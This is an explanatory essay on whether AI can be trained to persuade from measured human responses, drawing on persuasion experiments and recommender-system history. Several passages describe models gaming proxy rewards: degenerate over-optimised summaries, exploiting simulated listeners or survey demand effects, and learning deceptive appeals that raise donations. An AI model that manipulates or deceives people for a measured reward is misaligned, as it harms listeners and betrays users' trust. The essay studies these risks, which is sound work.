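# Persuasion as a hard-to-judge skill with measurable results: can AI be trained on what people do?

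## Why are some tasks hard to train AI on, and is persuasion one of them?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person thinks or does by communicating with them. Advertisers, political campaigns, charities and public health agencies all practise it, and many of them test it by sending different versions of a message to different people and comparing the responses. One of the largest such tests took place during the 2012 US presidential campaign. *Refining persuasion experiments, from vaccines to voting* (Ravven, 2015) reports that Barack Obama's canvassing teams tried different scripts on millions of potential voters and donors, and in later rounds used only the scripts that had worked.

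Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the script and hold the conversation as well. In a June 2026 study summarised in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), they out-persuaded expert humans on policy questions and in raising money for charity. How much better they become depends partly on how developers can train them. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Persuasion only partly fits that description, because it is hard to tell from reading a message how many people it will convince, but its effects show up in clicks, survey answers and donations.

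### Scores, verifiers and fuzzy tasks

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries outputs and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. A darts player who throws, looks at the score and shifts their aim is learning in roughly this way. The method needs a verifier, which is any procedure that scores an output well enough to train on. Sudoku has a very good one, because anyone can quickly check the rows, columns and boxes of a finished grid, even though filling it in may take an hour.

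When checking every new output would cost too much, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, on past results and use its predictions as the reward. Similarly, a cook who has seen how much food diners leave on hundreds of plates can make a fair guess at whether they will like a new dish. Such a prediction is a proxy, a quantity used in place of the one that matters because direct measurements are too slow, rare or expensive.

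Training a model hard against a proxy can go wrong. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) describes a 2020 experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model built from human judgements to score the summaries. The model's summaries became better than the ones the posters had written. But when the researchers optimised too hard for the score, the summaries became repetitive and offensive, and the researchers added a penalty for straying too far from the human examples.

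Cotra's article also defines a fuzzy task as one for which no simple, automatic training signal is adequate. Her examples include health advice and storytelling, and she contrasts them with the board game Go, where the final win or loss is the only signal a system needs. A wedding speech also fits this definition, because the guests may disagree about whether it was good and no program can settle the question.

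Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy and then ask how far people can trust their own judgement of the result. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because it is hard to specify what makes an answer correct, but people get it right. Much scientific judgement is both fuzzy and unreliable. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a light-carrying aether that does not exist. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) separates two causes of fuzziness: an unclear goal, and a clear goal whose success is hard to check. Persuasion mostly has the second problem. Raising more money for a charity is a clear goal, but it is hard to find out how much a given message contributed.

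### Why mathematics and code went first

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a November 2025 essay that to practice a task, a model must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and receive a reward for each one (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mathematics and code puzzles meet all three requirements. In his review of 2025, which Willison (2025) also quoted, Karpathy described training on automatically checkable rewards as a major new stage in building language models. During this training, models learned problem-solving habits such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps.

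Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; SWE stands for software engineering) points out that easy checks help a model while it is working as well as during training. The model writes tests, runs them, repairs what failed and repeats, so a bad decision along the way seldom ruins the result. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the essay estimates that models could handle jobs around 20 times longer than on the standard task set of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. Models' taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly.

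Even code tests are imperfect verifiers, because they measure only part of what a programmer wants. METR (2025) found that when AI agents worked on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, their working code often could not be merged without changes because of inadequate test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality. Tests were still good enough to drive very fast progress in AI coding, so training AI to persuade does not need a perfect verifier either.

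### Wei's five conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), turned the pattern into a general claim. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
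3. Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei's explanation is that a model can learn more per unit of time on a task with these properties, because training can take many steps and each step carries a lot of information. The last property is the easiest to add when it is missing, since averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score. Wei's example of a task that is hard to train on is inventing a new diet. Anyone can propose one in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

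Four common measures of persuasion do very differently on these conditions.

| Measure | Agreed truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Yes, the click is on record | Yes, seconds | Yes, across a whole website | Poor: a click may show curiosity and no change of mind | Yes, as a click rate |
| Surveyed attitudes | Mostly: people report their own view | Minutes | Partly: each answer needs a willing person | Poor for one person, better for an average | Yes, as points on a scale |
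| Donations | Yes, the money arrived | Minutes in an experiment, longer for a real appeal | Partly: each test needs people with money to give | Poor for one person, but the outcome is real conduct | Yes, as an amount |
| Votes | Yes for the total, but individual ballots are secret | No, often months | No, elections are rare | Poor: a great deal else affects a vote | Only as a share of the vote |

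Clicks do well on every condition except the one that ties the score to persuasion. Votes are closest to what a campaign wants, but they do worst on speed and scale. A longer copy of Karpathy's essay on the site MarketNews lists the time people spend watching videos, which is one measure of influence over them, with mathematics and code among the verifiable tasks that progress rapidly.

The "low noise" column covers two separate problems, chance and bias. A donor might have given anyway, so no single conversation can show that a message worked. Experimenters have to compare the average outcome among people randomly assigned to receive the message with the average in a control group. The difference is the persuasive effect. Chance errors tend to cancel as the number of people grows, but halving the error takes four times as many people. More data does not reduce bias. If alarming headlines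 collect clicks without changing anyone's mind, a model trained on a billion clicks will still learn to write alarming headlines.

Preparation can make answers easier to check. Wei's example is a mathematics competition, where someone has to work out the answer key once, and every later check is then trivial. The nearest equivalent for persuasion is a reward model trained on past experiments, which has the weakness that the Reddit summaries revealed.

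### Did it work, and was it fair?

The phrase "verifying persuasion" conflates two questions: whether a message changed the listener, and whether it did so by legitimate means. The answers can be very different, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a charity tests two appeals on similar groups of people. One explains truthfully what £20 will buy. The other falsely adds that a wealthy donor will double every gift made before midnight, and it raises more money. If the charity trains a model using the money received as the reward, the training will favour the second appeal, because the charity can't tell from the donation record whether someone gave for good reasons or because of a lie. A reward computed only from the result is called an outcome reward.

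Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A short survey may be enough to measure whether the essay persuaded its readers. Persuasive writing is therefore a much better training task when essays are judged by their effect on readers rather than by their truth.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contrasted persuading someone with helping them find out what is true, and credited the writer Wei Dai with this crisp version of the example. Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many strategies and see which work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find what will persuade him. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he reached the right answer. Christiano expected machine learning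 to widen the gap between the two tasks, since it can search a huge number of strategies for any goal that is easy to measure over a short period.

Christiano offers an argument but no data, and the argument applies best to questions like Bob's, which have no known correct answer. When the correct answer is known, an experimenter can score whether listeners end up believing it, and could train a model on that score. But much political and commercial persuasion concerns questions like Bob's.

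### An exception to the bottleneck

Some people who work on AI safety find a little comfort in how hard some tasks are to judge. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, observes that difficulty evaluating AI systems' work can slow the automation of research into more capable AI, as well as safety research. The same reasoning applies to other dangerous abilities. If developers cannot score strategic planning or political skill, AI should acquire those abilities later than mathematics and coding, which gives safety researchers more time.

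Persuasion may be an exception. The argument that it is one has four premises:

1. Experiments can measure the effect of a message on what people think or do.
2. Developers can use those measurements, or a reward model built from them, to train a model to persuade better.
3. The trained ability carries over from the measure used in training to behaviour of real consequence, such as votes or large purchases.
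4. All this happens faster than safety work advances.

The Obama campaign and the June 2026 study leave little doubt that experiments can measure persuasion. There is also some direct evidence that training works. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the persuasion scores even of small models, in environments built from existing records of people persuading one another. It is much less clear whether the effects carry over to consequential behaviour, because clicking a link or answering a survey is different from voting.

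Developers can get better feedback on persuasion than on safety work. Griffin, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), notes that developers can score some fuzzy tasks by their later effects. A document on company culture is hard to grade, but a company can measure its profits. Griffin adds that direct feedback is sometimes dangerous to collect. For example, nobody can test whether a superintelligent system is safe by releasing it and waiting for a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues likewise argue that capabilities research gets tight feedback while safety research has to rely on proxies. Testing persuasion directly carries less risk, at least for the developer, because a failed sales pitch only loses a sale and the harm from a successful manipulative one falls mainly on the listener. These differences do not establish how fast either persuasion or safety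 research will advance.

### The case that persuasion is hard to verify after all

The opposing view is that late, noisy and proxy-based feedback is what makes a task hard to verify. On this view, a campaign that wants votes is in much the same position as the inventor of a diet, and getting a number at the end does not make the task easy to train on. One commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics long before it became superhuman at persuasion, partly because evolution has already optimised people heavily for persuading each other and partly because the feedback loop is long. The June 2026 results are evidence against a very long gap, though most people mean more by "superhuman persuasion" than beating experts in an experiment.

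Another commenter replied that a system able to simulate a listener faithfully could try out arguments and keep those that work, which would remove the wait. But a simulated listener is a proxy, and a model can learn to exploit its quirks. A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* said that training requires both an environment that scales and a reward that the model cannot game. Rewards based on real people's responses are harder to game than those from simulations, but collecting them is slow and expensive.

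In Karpathy's account, practice requires a fresh start for each attempt. Conversation makes this difficult because hearing one pitch changes the listener. In an essay, Redwood Research divides tasks into those a model can check for itself as it works, those only the developer can check during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. It estimates that tasks in the first group have a big advantage and tasks in the second have a much smaller one. Persuading one particular person falls mostly into the second group. If the estimate is right, measurement should help persuasion, but far less than it helped software.

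Mass messaging is different, since a system that writes to a million people can treat each recipient as a new attempt and adjust as responses come in. The objection is also weaker when the measured outcome is close to the desired one. If a charity trains a fundraising model on money received, its main problem is chance variation. A party that wants votes in November but trains its model on survey answers in June is also assuming that those answers predict votes, which the training didn't test.

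## How is persuasion measured, and how much data does it take?

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three persuasion experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Each person first rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned people either to chat with an AI system that argued for one side or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again, and the researchers measured persuasion by subtracting the control group's average rating from the chat group's.

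If, for example, the chat group's average rose from 50 to 58 and the control group's from 50 to 52, the persuasive effect would be 6 points rather than 8, because people would have moved 2 points without the chat, perhaps because of the news or because the first question set them thinking. The same design works for a written message. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, reading a 200-word message by the model GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and talking to the model moved it by about 9.

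Points from different experiments are not always comparable. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked Americans for their agreement on a five-point scale, then counted each person as a supporter of the policy or not. A short video of someone arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition raised the share of supporters by 13.5 points, compared with a video unrelated to politics. The video was not necessarily twice as persuasive as GPT-4o's text, even though the number is twice as large, because a small change in agreement can turn many people into supporters if they start near the middle of the scale.

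The estimate of 13.5 points had a standard error of 1.3 points. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, which here means between about 11 and 16 points.

### Why chance has to choose the groups

People who choose to watch a candidate's video probably liked the candidate already. Researchers who compared them with people who didn't watch would credit the video with a difference that existed before anyone saw it. Randomly assigning who watches makes the two groups similar on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure.

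Random assignment can also fail without anyone noticing. Upworthy, a US media site, tested headlines by randomly showing visitors different versions and counting the clicks. Years later, a researcher noticed that in some tests the versions had reached suspiciously unequal numbers of people. Matias (2024), who had helped to publish the records, traces the likely cause to a web cache, which stores ready-made pages to help a busy site handle traffic. For about six months, the cache had probably shown one headline to everybody until it expired, then the next headline to everybody. A headline could therefore win because of who happened to visit while it was showing. For example, if an article about a celebrity had spread widely that day, the celebrity's fans might make up most of the audience.

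The fault may have affected 22% of the tests. Seven research teams that had drawn causal conclusions from the records repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and none of their findings changed materially. A system that trained on the results as they came in would have learned from the doubtful tests before anyone could exclude them.

### What survey answers get wrong

Some people click through a survey without reading it. If one participant in five answers at random, a true effect of 5 points will look like 4, and the experiment will need over 50% more people to detect it. Researchers therefore ask a question that only an attentive person would get right, and drop those who fail. They should ask it before showing the message. A dull message may lose more people's attention than a lively one, so dropping inattentive people afterwards could leave two groups that are no longer alike.

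People who leave the survey early cause the same problem. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US political campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable. For most of the surveys, Swayable kept no record of people who saw a video and left before answering. In the 22 surveys where its engineers could reconstruct that record, about 4% of people left, and only one survey showed a clear effect of the choice of video on who stayed.

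Participants may also guess which answers the researchers want and give those answers. Random assignment doesn't remove this error, called a demand effect, because only people who have seen the message know which way their opinions are supposed to move. A placebo, such as the videos about smoking or texting while driving that Swayable showed its control groups, doesn't fully solve the problem either. Demand effects do less harm when comparing two messages for the same candidate, because both reveal the same purpose and most of the error cancels. Less of it cancels if one message is much more blatant than the other, so a model trained on survey answers could earn reward by making its purpose obvious.

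### Can anyone tell by reading?

All this measurement would be unnecessary if experienced people could recognise a persuasive message. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they can. The researchers collected 172 real messages on 21 political issues from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One message, from a group that campaigns for legal cannabis, cited a Gallup poll in which 66% of Americans agreed with the group. The researchers measured the messages' effects in an experiment with 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects.

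Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Of the professionals, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Members of the public greatly overestimated the effects of messages in general, but once the researchers allowed for that, the professionals were not meaningfully better. Neither experience nor expertise on the issue made a difference.

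The professionals' result is slightly better than it looks, because the experiment used to score their predictions had chance errors of its own. If the true effects of messages vary by about as much as the errors in measuring them, even someone who always picked the better of two messages would agree with the experiment only 75% of the time. The professionals were still far from perfect. Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, although all three groups overestimated the effects.

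Audience ratings are also an unreliable measure of how persuasive a message is. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people often like messages that persuade them, but making a message more likeable does not necessarily make it change minds. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people rated several short messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. But when the researchers tested four messages on new participants, none consistently beat a standard public health message at increasing people's intention to follow the guidelines. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, that survey ratings of an advertisement's appeal could differ from what people did when they saw it online.

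Language models look like better judges. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 measured effects (1 would be perfect) and were at least as accurate as human forecasters'. According to the economist Bickley, a later version in *Nature* also covered 15 very large studies. These are the most useful here because each compared many treatments. GPT-4 predicted their results less accurately, but still about as well as the pooled forecasts of experts.

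In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the results of 276 experiments in real settings with 78% accuracy, though accuracy was lower on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Telling a strong treatment from a weak one across many topics is probably easier than ranking eight appeals for the same cause, which is what a campaign needs and what the political professionals failed to do. Predictions may therefore help campaigns discard bad messages, but finding the best one still takes an experiment.

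### How many people does a test need?

The usual formula for comparing two groups of equal size is

n per group = 15.7 × variance / difference²

The difference is the smallest effect the experimenter wants to be able to detect. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread. The 15.7 comes from two conventions. If there is no real difference, the test should give a false positive only 5% of the time, counting errors in both directions, which requires a measured difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. If there is a real difference of the chosen size, the test should detect it 80% of the time, which adds a margin of 0.84 standard errors. Together these give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, with the factor of 2 included because both groups contribute chance error.

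Two illustrations show what the formula means in practice. They use convenient round numbers and do not describe particular experiments.

Suppose a charity wants to detect a difference of 1 point on a 100-point attitude scale, and the standard deviation is 15. The variance is 225, so the charity would need 15.7 × 225 / 1², or about 3,500 people in each group. To detect a difference of half a point, it would need about 14,000 in each group.

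Asking people the same question before and after the message reduces the number of people a study needs. Suppose the final answers have a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 with the first answers. Researchers can cut the standard deviation to 15 by adjusting for each person's first answer. Without the first question, they would need almost 10,000 people per group.

For the second illustration, suppose a website wants to know whether a new headline has raised its click rate from 1% to 1.067%. This relative gain of 6.7% is about what Meta reported for a language model it had trained to write advertisements. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p × (1 − p), where p is the rate, so here it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The difference is 0.00067. The formula gives about 350,000 views for each version. The number is so large because about 99 viewers in 100 don't click, so the test has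 to distinguish roughly 3,500 clicks from 3,735.

In these examples, measuring clicks takes a hundred times as many people as measuring attitudes, but it may be much cheaper. A popular website can get 700,000 views without paying anyone. Campaign practitioners told Hewitt and colleagues that testing costs about $2.50 per respondent. At that price, comparing two messages in the attitude experiment would cost nearly $18,000, while a programmer can run a unit test for almost nothing.

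### Picking the best of ten

A campaign doesn't have to prove that one message beats another. It only has to choose well on average, and that takes less data.

If the true effects of ten messages have a standard deviation of 1 point and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 1 point, chance raises the standard deviation of the measured effects to √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking message will seem about 2.2 points better than average. Half of the variance in the measurements comes from chance, so half of that lead is luck, and the message's true lead is about 1.1 points.

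With the same standard deviation of 15 as before, a standard error of 1 point requires 225 people per message. (The control group doesn't affect the ranking, because the experimenter subtracts the same control average from every message.) So 2,250 people, costing about $5,600, are enough to gain 1.1 points on average, while it takes around 7,000 to establish that a single 1-point difference is real. For a similar reason, reinforcement learning can tolerate noise in individual scores, as long as the errors aren't biased in one direction.

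Testing more messages brings diminishing returns. Going from ten messages to 100 raises the expected gain from 1.1 points to only 1.8. The gain depends more on how much the messages' true effects differ. If T is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the standard error, the expected gain from ten messages is 1.54 × T² / √(T² + s²). This gain falls quickly once T is smaller than s.

The archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed shows how large T is for real political advertisements. It contains all 617 candidate video advertisements that Swayable tested for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 elections, with over 500,000 respondents, so nobody could have hidden the failures. The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' estimates for how likely people said they were to vote for a candidate, rescaled to 0 to 100. The last two columns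 show the results of applying the formula to those estimates.

| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Spread of true effects (T) | Gain from best of ten, standard error of 1 point | Gain from best of ten, perfect measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly below presidential level | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

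The spread of 1 point among the imaginary messages falls between the spreads found in 2018 and 2020. In the 2020 presidential race, the advertisements differed so little that a small test would have gained a campaign almost nothing. For the other 2020 races, the data are compatible with no real differences. But the spread averages about half the size of the effect, so advertisements that are 50% better or worse than average are common.

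The advertisements' features didn't reliably predict which ones would persuade better. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code the advertisements for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other qualities that academics and campaigners believe matter. In one set of elections, the main features together accounted for up to 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. But the features that worked in one set of elections usually didn't work in another. Pushiness came closest to being an exception. In both sets of 2020 races, pushier advertisements had larger effects on how favourably people rated a candidate, though not on how they said they would vote. Demand effects, in which respondents give the answers they think researchers want, might produce this pattern. These results are discouraging for a developer who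 wants to train a reward model on old campaign experiments, since the lessons of one election may not hold in the next.

Campaigns can still benefit from running new tests. In simulations of a typical US Senate race, Hewitt and colleagues found that campaigns should spend 10% to 13% of their media budget on testing. A campaign with $1 million gained about 1,600 votes from testing, on top of the 5,000 it would have gained without it. One with $5 million gained about 15,200 on top of 25,000, because it could afford more testing and show the winning advertisement to more people.

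The researchers estimated that advertisements have about a hundred times less effect in the field than in a survey, which is also why an experiment on real votes needs an enormous sample. To calculate these figures, they assumed that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion, which nobody had tested as far as they knew. If the advertisement that does best in the survey is also the one whose effect fades fastest, the campaign may have paid for a survey and still chosen the wrong advertisement.

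Headline testing avoids that problem because it measures real behaviour on the site where the headline will run. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The tests covered about 151,000 combinations of headline and image, which received 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks, but the average combination had only about 3,600 views. The formula suggests that a test of that size could reliably detect a rise from Upworthy's average click rate of 1.5% to about 2.3%, but nothing much smaller.

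Upworthy's editors watched results come in on a dashboard and stopped a test when they were satisfied, without calculating sample sizes or using a control group. Stopping this way favours versions with a lucky start, but the tests could still help editors choose a headline without being certain which was best.

Pooling the headline tests can reveal patterns that an average test is far too small to show. Matias describes a study of 22,743 of the tests, which found that negative words in a headline increased clicks and positive words reduced them. A model trained on all the tests could learn this pattern.

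## What happened when recommender systems were optimised for engagement?

Upworthy's editors picked the winner of each headline test themselves, but on Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), software called a recommender system decides which of other people's posts and videos to show each user first. Companies have tuned these systems to raise engagement for more than a decade, which probably makes them the longest-running attempt to train software on how people respond to messages.

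### How ranking works

Meta, which owns Facebook, explains that its system starts with all the new posts a user could see and considers thousands of signals, such as which posts the user has liked before. Platforms differ in the details, but ranking for engagement generally takes five steps:

1. The system collects the candidate posts, for example everything new from a user's friends, groups and followed pages.
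2. For each post, a model predicts the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which the company has chosen, and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It sorts the posts by score and shows the highest first.
5. It records what the user does, and the company retrains the model on those records.

In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). The prediction model serves as a reward model, so nobody has to say what makes a post good. The company still has to choose how much weight to give each kind of engagement, and changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts.

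In 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal (2021), working from leaked documents, reported that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. The table applies those weights to two invented posts. Each percentage is the chance that a particular user will take that action.

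| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Substantial comment | Score if every weight is 1 | Score with the 2018 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a puppy | 20% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.222 | 0.36 |
| Jab at a political party | 5% | 6% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, the puppy post scores much higher because likes are much more common than comments. With the 2018 weights, the political post scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.65, nearly twice as much as the puppy post, even though the user is still four times as likely to like the puppy post.

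### How Facebook and YouTube changed their measures

Facebook adopted the new measure after internal charts from late 2017 showed that people were liking, commenting and resharing less, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, explained the change publicly in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), telling users that the feed would favour posts that sparked conversations and meaningful interactions. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook gave reactions five times the value of a like because they signalled a greater emotional impact. But people also comment on posts that annoy them, and a post that makes them angry has an emotional impact too.

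Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the results. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people supposedly say, got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. The Journal reported that in many of the comments, people criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals did much worse. Peretti had a business interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed depended on going viral, but broader research fits his complaint. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje et al., 2021) found that posts about the opposing political side were particularly good at drawing comments and reactions, especially angry ones. The study does not show how much further such posts travelled because of the 2018 change.

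Facebook cut the value of a reaction to 1.5 likes in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In the example above, the political post would still lead by 0.44 to 0.29 after that cut if comments kept their weight of 30.

YouTube had a similar problem earlier. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over its search and recommendations in early 2011, the system was maximising clicks. Business Insider reports that views surged, but the team realised that the system was frustrating users, who clicked a lot and spent too little time watching. Viewers have to click on a video before they can find out that its title or thumbnail is misleading.

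In 2012, YouTube began to optimise for watch time instead. A spokeswoman said the aim was to reduce deceptive clickbait, according to Fortune (2019). Watch time is a better proxy because a viewer who feels cheated can leave, but creators soon tried to exploit it. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* describes some who shortened their videos so more viewers would reach the end, and others who lengthened them to collect more minutes. The company told them these tricks wouldn't reliably work, since the system rewarded videos for contributing to longer viewing sessions.

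Watch time also needed fixing. Fortune reported that by 2019 YouTube was developing a measure called "quality watch time", which might hold back inappropriate videos and those popular with small, active groups with extreme views. The company had not yet decided how the measure would work. YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its system's goals. Satisfaction is closer than a click to what a viewer wants, but the system can't observe it when ranking videos, so it has to predict it from earlier signals.

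### What users do and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

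The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less than the political tweets among the most recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter had already found in its own A/B tests that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the experiment measured their reactions to single tweets rather than any lasting change.

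The researchers also tried ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side, so it may introduce a bias towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same.

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that part of the mismatch on X comes from the weight the algorithm gives to replies. The researchers asked 715 US users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts leaned slightly the other way (−0.15). People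 mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is tentative, because it has not been tested experimentally and the data on personal engagement came from only 149 people. Epstein told Stanford HAI that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure (*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

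Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to what people want. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually choose with recommendations based on what they would ideally choose. People were more likely to follow the recommendations based on their actual choices, and enjoyed the results more. But they felt their time was better spent with the ideal ones, and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again. A company that maximises clicks may therefore lose money in the long run.

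### Time spent and political attitudes

Keeping people on a site is different from changing their minds, and several teams have measured both. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it.

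Two other teams used browser extensions to rearrange feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had a language model identify posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. They moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. *Science* published the work in 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. For example, one favoured posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and another added news from a range of credible sources.

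In the table, "degrees" are points on a 0-to-100 scale that people use to rate how warmly they feel towards a political party or its supporters.

| Experiment | Users and length | Effect on engagement | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: algorithm off | Facebook and Instagram users, three months | Substantial fall in time spent | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | About 1,200 X users, seven weeks | Up 0.14 standard deviations | Policy and news opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
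| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | About 3,760 X users, seven weeks | Down 0.06 standard deviations, possibly by chance | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727 X users, one week | No clear change | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529 X users, one week | No clear change | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
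| Stray and colleagues: five new rankings | 9,386 users, six months | Minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Gap between feelings towards the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The Meta experiment changed what people saw as well as how long they stayed. Chronological feeds contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but political attitudes did not measurably change. Stray and colleagues list three other experiments on Meta's platforms that also found no effect on polarisation. One limited reshares, one showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and one removed political advertisements.

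Gauthier and colleagues suggest why switching an algorithm off might do so little. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 60% higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who later turned the algorithm off would keep seeing those accounts, so an experiment that starts with long-time users of the algorithm may begin too late to measure its effect.

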